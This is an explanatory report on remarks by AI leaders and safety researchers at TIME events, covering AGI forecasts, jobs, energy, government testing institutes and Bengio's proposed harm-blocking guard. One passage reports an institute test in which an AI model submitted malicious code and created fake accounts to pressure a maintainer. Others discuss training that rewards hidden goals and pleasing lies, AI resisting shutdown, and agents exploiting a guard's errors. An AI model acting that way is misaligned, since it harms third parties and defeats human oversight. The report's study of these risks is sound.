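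The tax would also raise little compared with the cost of a universal income. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. At $12,500 for every job replaced, raising that much would require more than 250 million lost jobs, but only about 160 million Americans are employed. A tax of this size could at most pay for retraining or temporary support for people who lose their jobs.

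Economists have a better argument for a temporary tax. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which older workers in routine jobs can no longer change occupation. In the model, taxing robots is worthwhile while those workers are still employed, because it slows the fall in their wages. Once they retire, the best tax is zero. This result fits the view that the harm lies in the transition, but it assumes that younger people can find work that machines don't do.

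### Energy, minerals and control

Dubey also warned that AI needs vast amounts of energy and water, and that mining rare earth minerals for it was in some cases causing tensions over resources. At the New York Talk in autumn 2025, Chris Walker of Amazon Web Services, which runs data centers, was more optimistic. He said Amazon had been the largest corporate buyer of renewable energy for five years running, with 600 projects that could power 8 million American homes. Those figures cover Amazon's energy purchases, not its data centers' electricity use or the demand for water and minerals.

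TIME did not report any executive on these panels discussing whether people could lose control of AI. Dubey came closest, since "non-human driven" might describe systems that act without anyone directing them, and TIME's article adds that this can lead to unexpected outcomes. But he went on to talk about resources and jobs. At Cannes in June 2026, Lincoln Wallen of the visual effects company Framestore said that current AI systems "aren't controllable", meaning that artists can't get them to produce exactly what they have in mind. On the same panel, Dara Treseder, chief marketing officer of the sponsor, Autodesk, said that "humans are still in charge", and Javed doesn't report anyone challenging that.

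## What did lab leaders and safety researchers say at TIME's other live events?

This report also covers the TIME100 Summit and TIME's dinners and roundtables for AI leaders, which are separate from TIME100 Talks, because TIME questioned the heads of AI laboratories and researchers who study severe risks mainly at these events. Some speakers there talked openly about AI that people can't control.

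### Hassabis and Crawford on the pursuit of AGI

The fullest exchange took place at the Summit in New York on 23 April 2025. Nikhil Kumar, an executive editor at TIME, moderated a panel with Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind; Kate Crawford, an AI scholar at USC Annenberg; and Glenn Fogel, chief executive of the travel company Booking Holdings. A Booking Holdings subsidiary sponsored the Summit.

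Booth reports in *AI Leaders Debate Progress, Safety, and Global Impact at TIME100 Summit* that Hassabis saw a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years. By AGI, he meant a system that matches all human capabilities, "from creativity to reasoning". OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people at economically valuable work. That is arguably a lower bar, since a system could do most paid jobs without having an original scientific idea. Some of the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the shorter ones from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore exists because the companies are forecasting different things.

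Crawford objected to AGI as a goal. She said the term had "become a marketing term" with no benchmark for when anyone has reached it, and that people should ask how to build systems that benefit everyone. She gave examples of harm that don't depend on AGI, citing reports of technology that could help the US government track and detain immigrants, and the energy and materials that data centers consume.

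Crawford and Hassabis seem to have disagreed little about facts, since Booth does not report her disputing the 50% figure or him disputing her examples. They were also closer on definitions than the exchange suggests. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), an interview published four days later, Hassabis complained of "a lot of watering down" of the definition of AGI, which he said was done partly to raise money. Crawford had made almost the same complaint, but she wanted to talk about something else, while Hassabis wanted to restore the strict definition.

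In the same interview, Hassabis proposed his own benchmark, asking whether an AI system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. His test partly answers Crawford, but it would be hard to run. Current models' training data includes many accounts of relativity, so a developer would have to train a new model only on writing from before Einstein's discovery, of which there is far less. Almost no human would pass, so a system could fail and still do nearly everything people do.

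Hassabis and Crawford disagreed mainly about priorities. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and he hoped people would come to see it as the start of a "new golden era of discovery". He told Perrigo he would be very worried about society if something as transformative as AI were not on the way, because he doubted people would act together fast enough on problems such as climate change. But AlphaFold does only one scientific job. Its success is good evidence for building more specialized tools, and much weaker evidence that medicine or energy research needs a machine with every human ability, so Crawford could accept everything Hassabis said about AlphaFold and still reject AGI as a goal.

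Fogel thought "move fast and break things" was the wrong motto for technology this dangerous. He also pointed out that market incentives favor "progress on the bottom line" over society, which is a problem for both Crawford's alternative and Hassabis's.

All three wanted international cooperation. Hassabis said regulation is not much use "if it's only one small part of the world", since the technology is digital and crosses borders. This argument is good for a dangerous model that anyone can download from abroad, but poor for Crawford's immigration example, where a single government could stop its own agencies from using the technology. Hassabis also wanted technical ways to keep control, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works.

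Perrigo also pressed him on the military use of AI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that the company would not use its technology for military purposes, but Google has since sold AI services to the American and Israeli militaries. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values could no longer be taken for granted.

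He was less certain about the risk of AI escaping human control. Because distinguished researchers disagree about it, he concluded that nobody knows enough to quantify it. He saw some evidence that control may be easier than the most pessimistic people expected, but he still called the risk significant and wanted research to measure it in advance.

### AGI forecasts get shorter

Hassabis's forecast has changed a lot since the Summit. In June 2026, InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) quoted him as expecting AGI around 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it in two to three years, down from a previous range of three to five, as Hunt reports in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (2026). He gave the newer forecast in an interview with The Wall Street Journal's magazine, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*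 (2026), which adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

TIME reported that at its San Francisco dinner for AI leaders in September 2024, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted AGI by 2029, an even earlier date than Hassabis's first one. Kurzweil has defended that year since the 1990s, mainly by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing power.

| Date of forecast or report | Speaker | Forecast | Years implied |
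|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Kurzweil | AGI by 2029 | 2029 or earlier |
| April 2025 | Hassabis | 50% chance within five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | Around 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Within two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

In eighteen months, the latest year in Hassabis's range moved six years earlier, and his whole range now falls before the earliest year he gave at the Summit. The comparison isn't exact, because only the Summit forecast came with a probability. He does not seem to have lowered his standard. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis still means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and that he now calls his relativity question the "Einstein Test".

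Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that AI would "soon" be able to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. That prediction came true in November 2026, when a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. By Hassabis's standard this is not yet AGI, because an AGI would also have to be able to come up with a conjecture as interesting as Riemann's.

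### Amodei's virtual collaborators

Sam Jacobs interviewed Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at the TIME100 Davos Dinner on 20 January 2025. TIME reported that Amodei avoids the term AGI because it reminds people of science fiction, and prefers "powerful AI". He wanted a serious discussion of what such systems could do within the limits set by physics and human institutions, and said almost none of this was "in the public conversation".

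The new name, "powerful AI", does not by itself solve the problem Crawford raised, but Amodei had defined it in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could work on its own for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

For the year ahead, he more modestly predicted "virtual collaborators" that operate "a lot like a co-worker". He expected people to argue about their economic value, whether they would displace workers, and whether they were safe or "wreaking havoc".

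The collaborators have arrived, at least in software development. Coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, spread during 2025. By late 2026 they often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Whether they are "a lot like a co-worker" depends on the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Amodei was right about the kind of product, but people still have to check much of its work. The results are also evidence against powerful AI, as he defined it, having arrived in 2026, despite AI's record in mathematics.

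His question about havoc also turned out to be a good one, and one of the clearest examples involves his own company. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and left it connected to the internet, so ordinary customers would not have had the same system. The institute says no harm resulted.

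Amodei also warned Jacobs about the concentration of wealth. He said John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 19th century, that Elon Musk's was reaching the same share, and that AI could make the concentration five or ten times more extreme without intervention. Taken literally, one person's fortune would then equal 7.5% to 15% of annual GDP. TIME's article doesn't specify what intervention he wanted or report him discussing catastrophe, although he speaks of "immense and grave risks" in a World Economic Forum podcast.

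### Government testers at the 2024 dinners

Officials whose job was to test AI models spoke at two TIME dinners in autumn 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, appeared with Kurzweil in San Francisco. TIME reported that she discussed manipulated content in that year's elections, an issue she expected to matter "every year more and more", and the institute's work on detecting AI-made content and authenticating genuine information. She used President Biden's phrase "promise and peril" to describe AI in general. The article reports no remarks from her on testing advanced models, although OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed a few weeks earlier to give the institute access to theirs.

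The institute still had no legal power to stop a model's release. Kelly left in February 2025. In June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. As with Young's memo, less changed than the announcement implied. The center kept the voluntary agreements with companies and continued testing models, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

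Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, spoke at the London dinner a month after Kelly and was concerned about similar dangers. Her institute also dropped "safety" from its name in early 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute, and later ran the test that went wrong in July 2026. According to TIME, Leung's priority was "empirical data" about which risks were coming. She said there was a "big asymmetry" between what AI companies know about their systems and what academics and the public know. She wanted companies to keep improving their safety practices, but called a role for governments "completely non-negotiable". She was encouraged that China had taken part in Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

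Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who audits AI models, thought the talk of existential risk was part of a "massive hype". She said the models "don't actually live up to their claims", and pointed to the data, energy, water and badly paid labor behind them. Her remark about capabilities holds up poorly given what AI has since done in mathematics and software, but her other points are still valid, because a capable model can use just as much water and depend on the same underpaid workers as a poor one. She and Leung agreed that AI needs much better testing, though Birhane wanted it to cover the whole production process, not only the finished model.

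Amba Kak had made a similar case in a toast at the San Francisco dinner. She co-directs the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded. TIME reported that she wanted people affected by AI to have a say in how it is used, and that she praised nurses' unions for demanding that say in hospitals.

Yoshua Bengio thinks people focused on AI's short-term risks and those focused on its extreme risks have no good reason to compete. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with Pillay (2024), he compared them to people working on adapting to climate change and people working on preventing it. He pointed out that the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order both covered both kinds of risk. He also said that a dictator surrounded by yes-men would probably handle a catastrophic risk badly, so anyone worried about extinction should also care about democracy and human rights.

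### Bengio and Schmidt on pulling the plug

Bengio debated the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt at the Summit in April 2024, two days before the Washington Talk. The moderator, Stephanie Ruhle of MSNBC, introduced Bengio as ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Schmidt as "super, super excited". According to TIME, Bengio mainly argued that scientists "really have no idea" how to make AI follow society's norms, laws and values.

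Schmidt said industry leaders were asking for regulation. Bengio replied that the people in these companies don't want a catastrophe, but that the companies are racing to win. A company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a competitor, so good intentions are not enough without a rule that binds everyone. Schmidt gave companies three to five years, until some time between 2027 and 2029, to "get their act together". He worried more about institutions beyond Western control than about large American companies, because everybody is watching those companies.

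Both men expected a turning point when AI systems begin operating without human control. Schmidt called it "incredibly dangerous" and said, "We should unplug the computers." It is unclear what would count as that point. He could have meant AI that works for hours without a person approving each step, but companies now sell such systems and keep them running. If he meant AI that people can no longer stop, they would be unable to unplug it. The advice is useful only between those stages, when a system has begun to resist its operators but they can still switch it off, and only if they notice in time.

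### Training AI to be honest

In January 2026, Bengio told TIME's roundtable in Davos that he hoped LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded to build safe AI, would produce designs that "provide safety guarantees as the systems become bigger and we have more data". He also suggested, in TIME's paraphrase, that developers might set sufficient conditions for training systems to be honest.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain the idea behind these remarks more clearly, arguing that the usual way of training AI encourages hidden goals. A model first learns to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people approve of. Imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and training for approval can reward pleasing lies.

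Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the first half of this argument in a toast at TIME's San Francisco dinner in October 2025. He suspected that language models absorb human-like goals because developers train them to imitate people, and he called this a fundamental error. He compared humanity to passengers on a bus with no steering wheel and a blindfolded driver, which may be heading for a cliff. Russell wanted AI whose only purpose is to serve human interests. Bengio goes further by trying to build AI with no goals of its own.

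He and his co-authors call it "Scientist AI". It would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that could account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would learn to treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact or an example to copy. If an advertisement claims that a drug works, the drug may work or the company may just want to sell it. The proposal roughly defines honesty as giving the probability that the drug works, whatever the seller would say.

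The main objection is that people want AI that does things. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act will beat systems that only advise, because waiting for a person is slow and acting helps a system learn. The market has mostly developed as he predicted. A company that sold only a cautious forecasting system would probably lose customers to one that sold agents.

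Bengio proposes using the forecaster as a guard. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if that probability exceeds a set limit. An earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), works out how cautious the guard should be when it is uncertain which theory of the world is true.

Suppose the evidence leaves two theories. The first has a 90% probability and predicts a 1% risk of harm from an action, while the second has a 10% probability and predicts a 50% risk. The average risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, so a guard that uses the average with a limit of 10% would allow the action. The cautious guard instead multiplies each theory's probability by the risk it predicts and adopts the theory with the larger product. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so it adopts the second theory,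 treats the risk as 50% and blocks the action.

More data could strengthen the guarantee, because with enough of it the cautious estimate will almost certainly be no lower than the true risk. This holds only under certain assumptions, including that the true theory is among those the guard considers. The mathematics also assumes a perfect calculation, which a real guard, as a neural network, would only approximate. An agent under pressure to finish a task may find the actions for which the approximation is wrong. The guard reduces the commercial problem that Branwen described, since companies could go on selling agents, but it doesn't yet provide the guarantee Bengio asked for.

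The guard would also have to understand the world about as well as the agent it checks. This fits what Bengio told Pillay in 2024, that making AI more capable is acceptable if safety work keeps pace. He did not think it was keeping pace at the leading companies.

In Davos he also suggested that governments require AI developers and deployers to carry liability insurance, a policy that doesn't need a scientific breakthrough. Insurers would then have a financial reason to charge careless companies more. This could work for ordinary accidents, where insurers can learn from past claims. It would work less well for a catastrophe, which has no claims history and could cost more than any insurer owns.

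Bengio rejected the argument that competition with China rules out such measures. He said the Chinese government doesn't want people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons on its soil either, and recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had coordinated on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.
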